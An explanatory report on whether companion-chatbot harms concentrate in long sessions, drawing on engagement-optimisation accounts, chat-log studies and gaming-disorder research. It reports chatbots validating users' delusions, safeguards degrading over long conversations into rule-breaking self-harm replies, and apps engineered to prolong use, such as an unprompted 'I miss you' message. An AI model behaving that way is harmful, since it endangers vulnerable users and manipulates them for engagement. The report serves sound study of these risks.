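# Do the harms of companion chatbots concentrate in long sessions? Evidence from video games and from chatbot studies

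## What it means for harm to concentrate in long sessions

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. A large language model writes each of its replies based on the earlier messages. The term here covers products built for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and also ChatGPT, which many people use the same way. Californian law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours when the user is a minor, so it already treats long sessions as a hazard.

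*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The survey counted a few times a month as regular use, according to *Living with AI Companions* (2026). People understate this kind of use. In a study of Character.AI users described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, yet about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

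Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product so that people use it for longer or more often. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually frank account of the practice from Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app. The company turned signals from users' conversations into automatic labels, trained a second model on those labels to score replies, and had the chatbot discard its low-scoring candidates. It measured engagement by mean conversation length. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Other techniques are cruder, and one new user of Replika told Scientific American that she received a message saying "I miss you" two minutes after downloading the app.

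In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it does not measure success by time spent, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A product that draws someone back for ten minutes every evening scores well on return visits and poorly on session length. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, has asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, how they make money from user engagement.

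Chatbots are usually compared to video games because both are interactive, absorbing and open-ended, and because games have an official diagnosis, gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization defines by loss of control and its consequences. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly makes this comparison, but also cites gaming research in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely casual players. It concludes that high use alone cannot explain how people fare. The evidence for chatbot addiction is weaker still. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show a distinct behavioural addiction. Chatbots also differ from most games in that they tailor each reply to what the user has just written.

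### Messages, sessions, days and months

Researchers measure exposure to a chatbot in at least four ways, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest measure of use is the number of messages. Session length is the duration of one continuous stretch of use, which ends when the user takes a break. Studies differ on how long the break must be. Daily time is the total time spent in a day, and cumulative use is the total over weeks or months, regardless of how the user divided that time into sessions.

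Fang and colleagues measured use by daily time in their four-week trial of ChatGPT because people speaking to a chatbot exchange messages at a different rate from people typing. The 981 participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. The trial can therefore compare light daily use with somewhat heavier daily use, but it cannot show what happens in the third hour of a session. Very long sessions seem to be uncommon among companion users too. In an MIT Media Lab survey, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour, and only 15% logged on every day.

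The measures differ most among people who reported psychological harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chatbot logs of 19 such people. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation was only 14 messages long, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must contain a large share of the messages. Each person averaged roughly 250 conversations and 20,000 messages. It would be accurate to describe these people as having mostly short conversations, some enormous ones, or an extreme total.

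A conversation in such logs is usually a thread on the screen. This also differs from a session, because a user can open three threads in one evening or return to the same thread for a month. The difference matters because the model has no information about how long the user has been sitting there, but its behaviour can change with the conversation history, meaning the earlier messages it processes when it generates its next reply. Someone who sleeps for eight hours and then resumes yesterday's thread starts a new session with the old history intact.

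### Four accounts of the same pattern

Suppose that a regulator finds more harm in long sessions than in short ones. At least four different processes could have produced that result.

Under constant risk, every message carries the same small chance of harm, and long sessions are riskier only because they contain more messages. If the chance per message is p, the chance of at least one harm in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.1%, the risk is about 2% for a session of 20 messages and about 33% for a session of 400. The long session is more than sixteen times as likely to include at least one harm, but splitting its 400 messages into twenty sessions of 20 would leave the total risk at 33%.

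*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains a constant hazard rate using AI agents that attempt software tasks. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute, one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks. Ord has since concluded that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. But he also proposed the constant rate as a baseline for measuring departures, and it serves the same purpose for chatbots.

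Even at the baseline of constant risk per message, harm can appear to concentrate in long sessions. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 95 run to 20 messages and five run to 400. The five long sessions contain 2,000 of the 3,900 messages, so they will also contain about half of the harmful ones. It would be accurate to report that about half of all harm occurs in the longest 5% of sessions, but a regulator could not tell from that figure whether the risk per message rises with length, as it must if length itself is dangerous.

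**Late rise.** On this account, the risk per message rises during the session. The cause might be the model, whose safeguards weaken as the history grows, or the user, who is tired and has stopped checking what the chatbot tells them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges the first cause and gives the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, then offering an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages. If the risk in the 400-message session stayed at 0.1% per message for the first half and tripled for the second, the total would be about 55% instead of 33%. Splitting the session up would now help, provided that the break removes the cause. A night's sleep may be enough if the cause is the user's tiredness, but if it is the long history, the user has to start a new thread.

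**Build-up.** Harm may instead accumulate over months, through sessions of any length, as the user drops friends, comes to need the chatbot or settles into a false belief, and ending a session does not undo it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, found a median of 12 months of use, which suggests slow accumulation. But the harm could still have occurred within a single week at the end of that period, and the analysis names both growing reliance and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as possible mechanisms. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes separate sets of tests for danger that emerges within one long conversation and danger that emerges across several conversations.

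Selection can make risk appear to rise late in a session when it does not. People who are already lonely, distressed or becoming delusional may stay longer, in which case length would be a symptom of their vulnerability. If 90 people face a risk of 0.05% per message and stop after 20 messages, while 10 people who are more vulnerable face 0.5% and continue to 400, the average risk over the first 20 messages is just under 0.1% per message. From message 21 onwards, only the vulnerable 10 remain and the average is 0.5%. Pooled data would show risk rising about fivefold during a session, although no individual's risk had changed.

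This is an old problem in survival analysis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves researchers fit to agents' success rates are often compatible with a hazard that rises, stays flat or falls within each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the same curve more precisely does not help distinguish these cases, but repeated runs of the same task do, under certain assumptions, and so does running the same task at two lengths. The equivalent for chatbots would be to follow the same person through short and long sessions, or to give a model the same message after a short conversation and after a long one.

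Some published figures suggest that risk is unevenly spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.03% of messages, and 0.15% of users active in a given week, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If every message had the same independent 0.03% chance of showing such signs, an average of five messages per user per week would be enough to produce the 0.15%. If the average user sends more than that, the flagged messages must be bunched among a small number of people. Selection, a late rise or a build-up would each produce such bunching.

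The accounts make different predictions once the comparison stays within one person:

| Account | Risk per message late in a session, compared with early | Total risk if 400 messages become twenty sessions | Risk per message after months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | Same | Same | Same |
| Late rise | Higher | Lower, if breaks reset the cause | Same at the same point in a session |
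| Build-up | Almost the same | Same | Higher |
| Selection | Same | Same | Same, but heavy users start out at higher risk |

More than one of these can be true at once. Stanford HAI describes a vicious circle in which people with few social contacts start using companions intensely, lose more of those contacts and grow lonelier. In that case, selection leads to a build-up. Fang and colleagues note that earlier research found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the chat logs, where declarations of romantic interest are much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues say only that such talk "could promote or result from" over-engagement.

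### Harmful replies and harm to the person

The calculations above used the word "harm" loosely. Studies of chatbots use it for both harmful replies, such as those that endorse a delusion or supply a method of self-harm, and harm to the user, such as a psychotic episode, lost sleep, or a lapsed friendship.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and scored each model's next reply. When 350 earlier messages were placed before the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is direct evidence about how replies change with conversation length, but no user read those replies, so the test cannot show how many people they would have hurt. In contrast, the main outcomes in the trial by Fang and colleagues are users'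 questionnaire scores for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, and a worse score at week four does not show which replies, if any, caused it.

Either kind of harm can occur without the other. One user may dismiss a dangerous answer, while another may give up every evening to a chatbot whose individual replies no clinician would fault. In almost half of the cases in the 185 reports of harm, the chatbot had validated the user's delusions. In the rest, either it had not done so or nobody recorded it.

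Estimating the risk to a person therefore requires both the rate of harmful replies and the chance that a harmful reply injures the person who reads it. If 0.1% of replies are harmful and one in fifty of those does real damage, the risk of injury over 400 messages is about 0.8%, compared with a 33% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a harmful reply causes injury, and it may change with session length. A user who would have dismissed a bad answer at nine in the evening might act on it at four in the morning, in which case the risk rises late in the session even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

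Research on gaming measures players' mood, sleep and loss of control, but nothing comparable to a chatbot's harmful reply. It can therefore suggest how long sessions affect people, but not whether a model's safeguards keep working during them.

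## How gaming disorder is diagnosed, and the place of time in it

Doctors and health ministries around the world classify illness with the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, lists both gaming disorder and gambling disorder as disorders due to addictive behaviours. Anyone who cites the gaming diagnosis as a precedent for limiting long chatbot sessions needs to know how time figures in it.

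### The ICD-11 entry

The current entry, which Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* reproduces, describes a persistent or recurrent pattern of gaming, online or offline. The person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority and continue despite harm, and the pattern must cause serious distress or impairment.

Impaired control is the only one of these that mentions duration. The entry lists "onset, frequency, intensity, duration, termination, context" as examples of what a person may fail to control. Duration therefore matters when the player can't control it, and the entry sets no threshold for it. Someone who plays a new game for ten hours on a Saturday, as planned, has not lost control of duration. A player who has resolved to quit but still plays for twenty minutes before work every morning has lost control over onset and frequency without ever having a long session.

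Gaming must also have come to take priority over other interests and daily activities. Hours alone cannot show whether this has happened, because it depends on the rest of the person's life. Twenty hours a week might replace television for one player and a job for another.

The third feature is that the person keeps gaming, at the same level or more, despite negative consequences. WHO's fuller guidance for clinicians gives family conflict, poor school results and damage to health as examples (reprinted in *Gaming disorder*, Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026).

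The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in an important area of life, such as family, education or work. The 2018 wording, as quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes 'gaming disorder' diagnosis official*, mentioned only impairment, so the current entry appears slightly broader. The clinical guidance rules out the diagnosis if another mental disorder, such as a manic episode, or the effects of a drug better explain the gaming.

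These features should normally have been present for at least 12 months. If the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement, a clinician can shorten that period, and the guidance suggests six months. One of its examples of severity is gaming that continues "for days at a time without respite". The guidance also warns that disrupted sleep, diet and exercise can damage health, particularly when people play for very extended periods. These are the only places where it gives weight to very long sessions, which can shorten the period required for a diagnosis but cannot replace any other requirement.

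Many hours of play are therefore not enough for a diagnosis. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, state that clinicians should not diagnose the disorder from frequent gaming alone, and that ICD-11 gives time much less weight than the effects on a person's life. They add that hours of play are an incomplete measure because they leave out time spent thinking about games, discussing them or looking up tactics. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes significant impairment a condition of the diagnosis. It also advises players to watch how much time they spend, "particularly when it is to the exclusion of other daily activities", but this is general advice to the public.

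A case study in Hadinata and colleagues' article shows that long sessions and the diagnosis can coincide. Ben, a 22-year-old law student, took up World of Warcraft after a breakup. His diary for one week includes a session from 8 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Saturday and an eleven-hour session on Saturday night. He meets the ICD-11 criteria because he finds it hard to stay away from the game, has dropped friends and hobbies, and keeps playing even though he is failing exams. The diary also records between 12 and 24 cans of beer a day, so gaming may not account for all the harm.

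### Hazardous gaming

ICD-11 has a separate category, hazardous gaming, that includes time as a possible source of danger. Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming* defines it as a pattern of gaming that appreciably increases the risk of physical or mental harm to the player or to other people. The increased risk may come from how often someone plays, "the amount of time spent on these activities", the neglect of other things, risky behaviour connected with gaming, its adverse consequences, or some combination of these, so time alone could be enough. World Of Taxonomy's *Gaming disorder* lists hazardous gaming as an exclusion from the gaming disorder entry.

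Hazardous gaming is the category in the classification of gaming that most resembles California's three-hour break reminder for minors, if any does. But its entry gives no number of hours, and "amount of time" could mean one ten-hour session or ten one-hour sessions. GamesIndustry.biz repeatedly asked WHO what it meant by "excessive" use, and a spokesperson eventually pointed to the hazardous gaming entry, which does not define the term.

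Some specialists think the gap between the two categories is too wide. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2024) proposed an intermediate diagnosis, harmful gaming, for people whose persistent gaming has damaged their health but who are not addicted. Their definition also requires actual harm and sets no limit on hours.

### The DSM-5 proposal and the experts' verdict

In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association proposed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, and the disorder still has that provisional status. A person qualifies if their gaming causes significant impairment or distress and they meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months. The criteria are preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance (a need to spend increasing time playing), failed attempts to control the gaming, loss of other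 interests, continued use despite problems, deceiving others about how much they play, gaming to escape or relieve a bad mood, and risking or losing a relationship, job or education.

DSM-5 requires any five or more of nine criteria, which can be met in 256 ways, whereas ICD-11 requires all of its features together. This makes a large difference to how many people qualify. *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues, 2021) cites a Korean study of high-risk adolescents in which 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and only 6.4% met those of ICD-11. *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) also reports a higher rate with DSM-5 in a large representative sample of young Swiss men.

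Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked specialists which criteria they consider useful for diagnosing gaming disorder. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the rest of the panel answered, and then rate the disputed statements again. They invited 40 people from a list of 200 specialists, and 29 took part, none of whom dropped out between rounds. Of these, 24 had both treated patients and published research on the disorder, and the panel included scholars who had opposed recognising it.

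The experts answered three questions about each criterion: how important it is in the way the disorder shows itself, how well it distinguishes normal from pathological play, and how well it predicts that the problem will persist or return. If at least 80% rated a criterion "very" or "extremely" important on a question, that counted as agreement to include it, and if 20% or fewer did, that counted as agreement to exclude it. Opinions were stable after three rounds.

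The table gives the percentage of experts who rated each criterion very or extremely important.

| Criterion | Typical of the disorder | Separates normal from pathological play | Predicts persistence or relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICD-11** | | | |
| Impaired control | 93 | 93 | 83 |
| Rising priority | 83 | 79 | 76 |
| Continuation despite harm | 93 | 97 | 86 |
| Serious impairment | 100 | 90 | 90 |
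| **DSM-5** | | | |
| Preoccupation | 76 | 31 | 31 |
| Withdrawal | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Tolerance | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Failed attempts at control | 93 | 86 | 83 |
| Loss of other interests | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Continued use despite problems | 90 | 83 | 83 |
| Deceiving others | 10 | 17 | 14 |
| Escape or mood regulation | 24 | 10 | 31 |
| Lost or risked relationship, job or education | 93 | 86 | 86 |
| **Suggested by the panel** | | | |
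| Health consequences | 86 | 69 | 34 |
| Craving | 69 | 38 | 45 |
| Dissociation | 24 | 7 | 14 |

The experts largely supported the ICD-11 features, although rising priority fell one expert short of the threshold for agreement that it separates normal from pathological play. Their views of the DSM-5 criteria were much more mixed. Five of those criteria did not reach agreement on any question, and five are enough for a DSM-5 diagnosis. A player who was distressed, preoccupied with games and irritable without them, and who played more and more, lied about it and used games to cheer up, could therefore be diagnosed without having lost control over their play.

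Two of the nine DSM-5 criteria, tolerance and deception, concern the amount of play. The panel rejected both on all three questions. Only two experts thought tolerance was important to how the disorder appears, and only one thought it predicted persistence. Critics had long doubted that tolerance could identify a problem, because an enthusiastic player may also want to play more each month.

The panel was slightly less critical of mood regulation. It agreed that this criterion does not distinguish normal from pathological play, but remained divided on the other two questions. Many people turn to companion chatbots for emotional support, and if seeking comfort does not distinguish troubled gamers from healthy ones, it is unlikely to distinguish troubled chatbot users from healthy ones.

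Dissociation, one of the criteria that panel members suggested themselves, comes closest to an effect of long sessions. It covers being deeply absorbed while playing, losing track of time and failing to notice one's surroundings. Only two of the 29 experts thought it could distinguish healthy from pathological gaming.

A Delphi study measures what specialists believe, and they could all be wrong in the same way. This one did not test the criteria on patients or follow players to see whose problems lasted. Still, the experts chose not to make the amount of play or absorption in it central to the diagnosis, though they could have.

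### The dispute over the diagnosis

WHO began holding annual expert meetings on the subject in 2014, and 66 experts from 25 countries eventually took part. According to Musetti and colleagues, most psychiatrists and clinically minded psychologists supported the new diagnosis, while the opponents came mainly from media psychology. The games industry also objected, but WHO's member states adopted ICD-11, including gaming disorder, in May 2019. Experts remain divided, and the University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* puts support for the diagnosis among them at roughly half.

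One objection is that the diagnosis turns enthusiasm into an illness. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist interviewed in the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* (2018), considers the criteria vague and fears that they will stigmatise players. He recalls that the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg invented "Internet Addiction Disorder" in the 1990s to parody psychiatric manuals and was alarmed when people identified with it.

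Defenders of the diagnosis answer that without impairment there is no disorder, however much someone plays. Henrietta Bowden-Jones, who was about to open a British clinic for gaming disorder when the Royal College interviewed her, compares gaming with football. She says five hours a day would be fine for a child who still did their homework and went to school, but not for one who missed a year of school. She would also exclude people who spend a few days finishing a game from the diagnosis.

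The impairment requirement is a good answer as far as the definition goes, and the lower rates under ICD-11 suggest that it makes a difference, but it is less certain that clinicians apply it consistently. *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder* describes a Chinese study in which pairs of psychiatrists interviewed 200 players aged 15 to 18 together and diagnosed them separately. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.545 under ICD-11 and 0.622 under DSM-5, so the stricter ICD-11 definition did not improve agreement.

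Critics also argue that problematic gaming is a symptom of other problems. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, from which Ferguson and colleagues concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and ADHD. On this view, people play heavily because they feel bad. Przybylski similarly argues that if socially anxious people play more World of Warcraft, the simplest explanation is that they find it easier to meet others online.

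This is the selection account again, in which heavy use is a sign of existing vulnerability. Bowden-Jones concedes much of it. The most debilitated patients she had seen came from families with a history of addiction or disruption, or had other psychiatric illnesses. But she points out that the same is true of many pathological gamblers, and that some parents describe children who were thriving at school and in sport before they took up games. A habit that begins as a way of coping can still become one that a person cannot stop, so evidence about its origins does not settle whether it deserves its own diagnosis.

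The diagnosis is also less stable than one might expect of a chronic condition. In a study by Hong and colleagues that Musetti and colleagues discuss, 60.4% of diagnosed participants had a different diagnostic status a year later. Loss of control, the feature most closely tied to being unable to end a session, changed in 55.7%. These changes would fit the critics' view that problem gaming is a temporary response to other troubles, but many participants had mild cases, which tend to fluctuate anyway.

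The practical case for the diagnosis is that people are already seeking help. A Japanese clinic for internet addiction that opened in 2011 could not keep up with demand, the Royal College reports, and in many countries insurers and health schemes pay only for the treatment of recognised disorders. The critics quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *World Health Organisation adds gaming disorder to the International Classification of Diseases* accepted that recognition could have benefits but thought the wider risks outweighed them. Some also feared that a fixed definition would encourage researchers to confirm it instead of investigating what is wrong with these patients. Treatment research has advanced only a little since then. Hadinata and colleagues find that cognitive behavioural therapy has the best evidence, though they call even that relatively weak, and that there is too little evidence to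 recommend any medication for gaming disorder alone.

Patients who cannot get help are a good reason to have a diagnosis, but their need does not show that gaming caused their problems. Defenders of the diagnosis also do not treat the length of play as the problem in itself. Bowden-Jones has patients who play for 10 to 14 hours a day, but her concern is that they cannot stop.

### How common it is

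Estimates of the prevalence of gaming disorder vary widely. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (2020) combined 53 studies with estimates from 0.16% to 21.76% and an average of 3.05%, according to the summary in *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore*. Hadinata and colleagues cite a 2023 review that gave a global figure of 5% and a range of 0.8% to 17%. The most recent large analysis, *Prevalence of Internet gaming disorder in young adults* by Longobardi, Mastrokoukou and Badenes-Ribera (2026), covers 93 studies and 149,601 people aged 18 to 35. It found an average of 6.1%, or 8.1% in samples of gamers only, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *More than 6% of young adults suffer from Internet Gaming Disorder*.

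Estimated rates vary partly because researchers sample different groups. Rates are higher among young people, men and participants in Asia, and a sample of gamers will contain a higher share of problem gamers than a sample of the whole population. PsyPost's *How widespread is internet gaming disorder among young adults* reports that larger studies also tend to find lower rates, which suggests that small or unrepresentative samples push the average up.

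The choice of criteria also matters. None of the studies in the older meta-analyses summarised in the Singapore paper used the ICD-11 criteria. A later study of 560 people in China and the UK used them and found a prevalence of 1.8%. In 2018, Bowden-Jones guessed that proper screening would put the true figure below 1%. *Global prevalence of internet gaming disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing meta-analyses and calls for more consistent criteria and assessment tools.

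Even a fairly accurate questionnaire will exaggerate how common a rare condition is. Suppose 1% of people have gaming disorder, and a questionnaire detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The measured prevalence would be about 5.9%, and more than four in five of the people flagged would not have the disorder. The same arithmetic applies to questionnaires about problematic chatbot use.

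Gaming disorder is a pattern of gaming that normally lasts at least a year, so these figures don't estimate how many people play for too long at a stretch. The ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria don't imply that harm begins after a certain number of hours in one sitting. Researchers need records of actual play to find out whether long sittings worsen a player's mood or sleep.

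## What measured play shows about session length, mood and sleep

In PowerWash Simulator, the player runs a small cleaning business and hoses dirt off things such as skateparks and Ferris wheels. FuturLab, the game's developer, worked with researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute on a special edition that prompted players to report how they felt while playing. The resulting study comes closer than any other gaming research to recording mood from the start of a session to the end.

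### Mood during a session

The special edition paused the game up to six times an hour to ask one question. The mood question was "How are you feeling right now?", and players answered on a slider from "Very bad" to "Very good", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Players also had a one in ten chance of getting the mood question at login, before play began. Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, in *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (2024), analysed 162,325 mood reports from 67,328 sessions by 8,695 adults.

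Average mood rose by 0.034, from 0.749 before play to 0.783 during it. The study's model estimates that individual changes follow a bell curve around this average, with a standard deviation of 0.058. From that spread, rather than from a count of players, the study predicts that 72.1% of similar players feel better during play than before it. For the other 27.9%, mood would typically stay flat or fall.

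The researchers fitted a second model to track when mood changed. In this model, mood rose by 0.068 within the first 15 minutes, then levelled off and stayed above its starting point for the next few hours. If a simple version of the late-rise account were right, and sessions got worse as they went on, mood should have fallen again.

Few sessions were long enough to test that account properly. The median session lasted 39 minutes, and about one in ten lasted three hours or more, which is where the published curve stops. The researchers removed the 0.3% of sessions that lasted more than five hours, because they thought such sessions were probably different in kind as well as rare. The study therefore provides less evidence about the third hour of play than about the first, and none about the sixth.

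The later part of the curve also depends on who is still playing. Someone whose mood drops after an hour can quit, and the third-hour reports then come from people who were happy to continue. Some evidence suggests that this bias is small. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, used 101,602 sessions of the same game to test whether people play longer when they feel competent and free to do what they want. If a player's rating of these feelings rose from a usual 1 out of 10 to 10, the expected session would be only 5.9 minutes longer, and the true difference could be zero. Dissatisfied players apparently do not leave much earlier than satisfied ones, although this kind of satisfaction is not the same as mood.

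The study also had no comparison group, which is a more basic problem. People who sit down to play have often just finished work, and their mood might have risen as much if they had read a book. Looking forward to the game may also have lifted players' mood before they answered the first question, in which case the study would understate the gain. The players who started in the worst mood gained the most, but people who are asked at an unusually bad moment are likely to report a better mood later even without playing.

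The participants were also volunteers who already owned the game. Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) recruited them through social media, word of mouth and links in the game, and rewarded them with decorative items for answering questions (*An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being*). PowerWash Simulator is a calm game, and the research edition had no multiplayer mode. The results may not apply to a competitive shooter, where a losing streak could easily change a player's mood over a long evening.

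The rise in mood is modest, and much closer to the rise associated with shopping than with music. Vuorre and colleagues cite rises of 2% for reading, 3% for shopping and 7–9% for listening to music, although the University of Oxford's *New study reveals positive mood changes during video game play* compares the game's effect with all three. The researchers did not ask players how they felt the next morning, so the study could miss harms that follow an enjoyable session, such as a missed exam.

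### Play time recorded by game companies

Most older research on gaming and well-being relied on players' own estimates of how much they played, and these estimates are inaccurate. In one study of Animal Crossing: New Horizons, players with an extra hour of recorded play reported only 30 more minutes. Researchers have therefore begun to persuade companies to share their play logs.

*Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) used play logs from Electronic Arts for 471 players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and from Nintendo for 2,756 players of Animal Crossing. People who had played more in the previous two weeks reported slightly better moods. Later researchers judged the correlation to be probably negligible. Only about 0.2% of the players invited for the first game took part, and 1.75% for the second. A single survey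 cannot show whether playing improves people's mood or cheerful people play more.

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, dealt with part of that problem by following people over time. It combined six weeks of logs from 38,935 players of seven games with three surveys, two weeks apart. Its model separates stable differences between people from changes within one person, to show whether people feel different after playing more than they usually do. An extra hour of play a day predicted a change of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16, and a change of −0.04 points on an 11-point life satisfaction scale. The researchers estimate that the average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference in mood.

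Many participants dropped out, and those who did were younger and less satisfied with their lives. When the researchers supposed that the dropouts had been feeling worse than the model assumed, the estimated effect of play became positive, so they do not seem to have missed a harm through this kind of dropout. The estimate became negative when they supposed that the dropouts had been feeling better. It is impossible to tell from the data which supposition is right.

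People also switch between games, so a log from one game doesn't record all their play. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used Nintendo's records of 703 American adults, covering 150 games and more than 140,000 hours. It found no clear relationship between well-being and play over any of the periods it tested, which ranged from the last hour to the last year. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter. Just over half of the participants had not played any of the recorded games in the two weeks before the survey, and only 30 had played in the previous few hours.

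People's views of their gaming were more informative. Ballou and colleagues asked whether games helped or interfered with work, social life, thinking, emotions and daily routines. Each additional point toward "helped" on the seven-point scale went with about 0.24 points more well-being on a five-point scale, however much the person played. The questionnaire is new and untested, and unhappy people may be quicker to blame their gaming.

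*All BANG, little buck* also looked at what gaming replaces. For 30 days, 555 American players said what they would probably have done instead of their latest session. In 40% of answers, they named something important, such as sleep, work, exercise or seeing friends. On those days, they rated how well their basic psychological needs were being met 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. This is a surprisingly small effect if long sessions do harm by crowding out the rest of life, although the estimate relies on players' guesses about what they would have done.

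These studies are useful evidence against the build-up account, at least for the average adult over weeks or months. They provide much less evidence about long sessions. Most of them add up each person's play over a day or a fortnight, regardless of session length. They also discard the most extreme records, since a very long session is often a logging error or a console left on.

| Study | Players | What the researchers excluded | Main estimate |
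|---|---|---|---|
| PowerWash Simulator, Vuorre and colleagues | 8,695 | Sessions over 5 hours | Mood 0.034 higher during play, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Seven games, Vuorre and colleagues | 38,935 | Sessions over 10 hours | Mood 0.03 higher per extra daily hour, on a 13-point scale |
| Nintendo Switch, Ballou and colleagues | 703 | People with over 24 hours of play logged in a day | Current mood 0.08 higher per extra daily hour, on a 5-point scale |
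| Daily diaries, Ballou and colleagues | 555 | Sessions over 8 hours and days over 16 hours | Need satisfaction 0.06 lower when play replaced something important, on a 7-point scale |

Even without these exclusions, an average could easily hide harm that occurs only in very long sessions. Suppose that 0.3% of sessions last more than five hours, and that each lowers the player's mood by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, about six times the average gain from PowerWash Simulator. Average mood across all sessions would fall by 0.0006, which no study of this kind would detect, although the effect on those players would be large.

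### Five hours or more without a break

*The roles of binge gaming in social, academic and mental health outcomes* (Tse, Pang and colleagues, 2025) defines binge gaming as playing for at least five hours in a row. It reports a survey of 2,592 pupils in Hong Kong with an average age of just under 12. Almost a third had binged in the past month (38.3% of the boys and 24.0% of the girls).

The binge gamers reported more symptoms of gaming disorder, more depression and worse sleep than other gamers. Some of this could reflect how much they played in total, so the researchers adjusted for daily gaming time. The table shows the differences in standard deviations before and after that adjustment. All the figures are also adjusted for age.

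| Outcome | Boys, before | Boys, after | Girls, before | Girls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming disorder symptoms | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Depression | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Poor sleep | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

After the adjustment, about half of the gap in gaming disorder symptoms disappears, but most of the gap in depression remains. Tse and colleagues report that an earlier study of 5,356 young Swiss men found similar associations after the same adjustment. A third of those men had binged in the past year, and 6.1% did so at least weekly.

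Of the survey evidence, this comes closest to supporting the idea that long sessions are worse than the same amount of play in short ones, but the support is weak. The pupils estimated their own daily play, and adjusting for an inaccurate estimate removes only part of the effect of total time. Each pupil also answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the bingeing or the depression came first. A depressed child with nowhere to go on a Saturday may well play all afternoon, which would be a selection effect. The survey had no questions about how pupils felt before or after a binge.

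The most serious harm linked to long sessions is death. Kuperczko, Kenyeres and colleagues (2022), in *Sudden gamer death*, searched the internet for people who had died during or after gaming, other than by violence or accident, and found 24 cases up to 2021. In 18 cases, the person had been playing for around a day or longer with little rest. Five died of a pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot travels to the lungs. Sitting still for many hours and drinking too little both make clots more likely. An abnormal heart rhythm probably caused many of the other deaths, and exhaustion and lack of sleep may have contributed to it.

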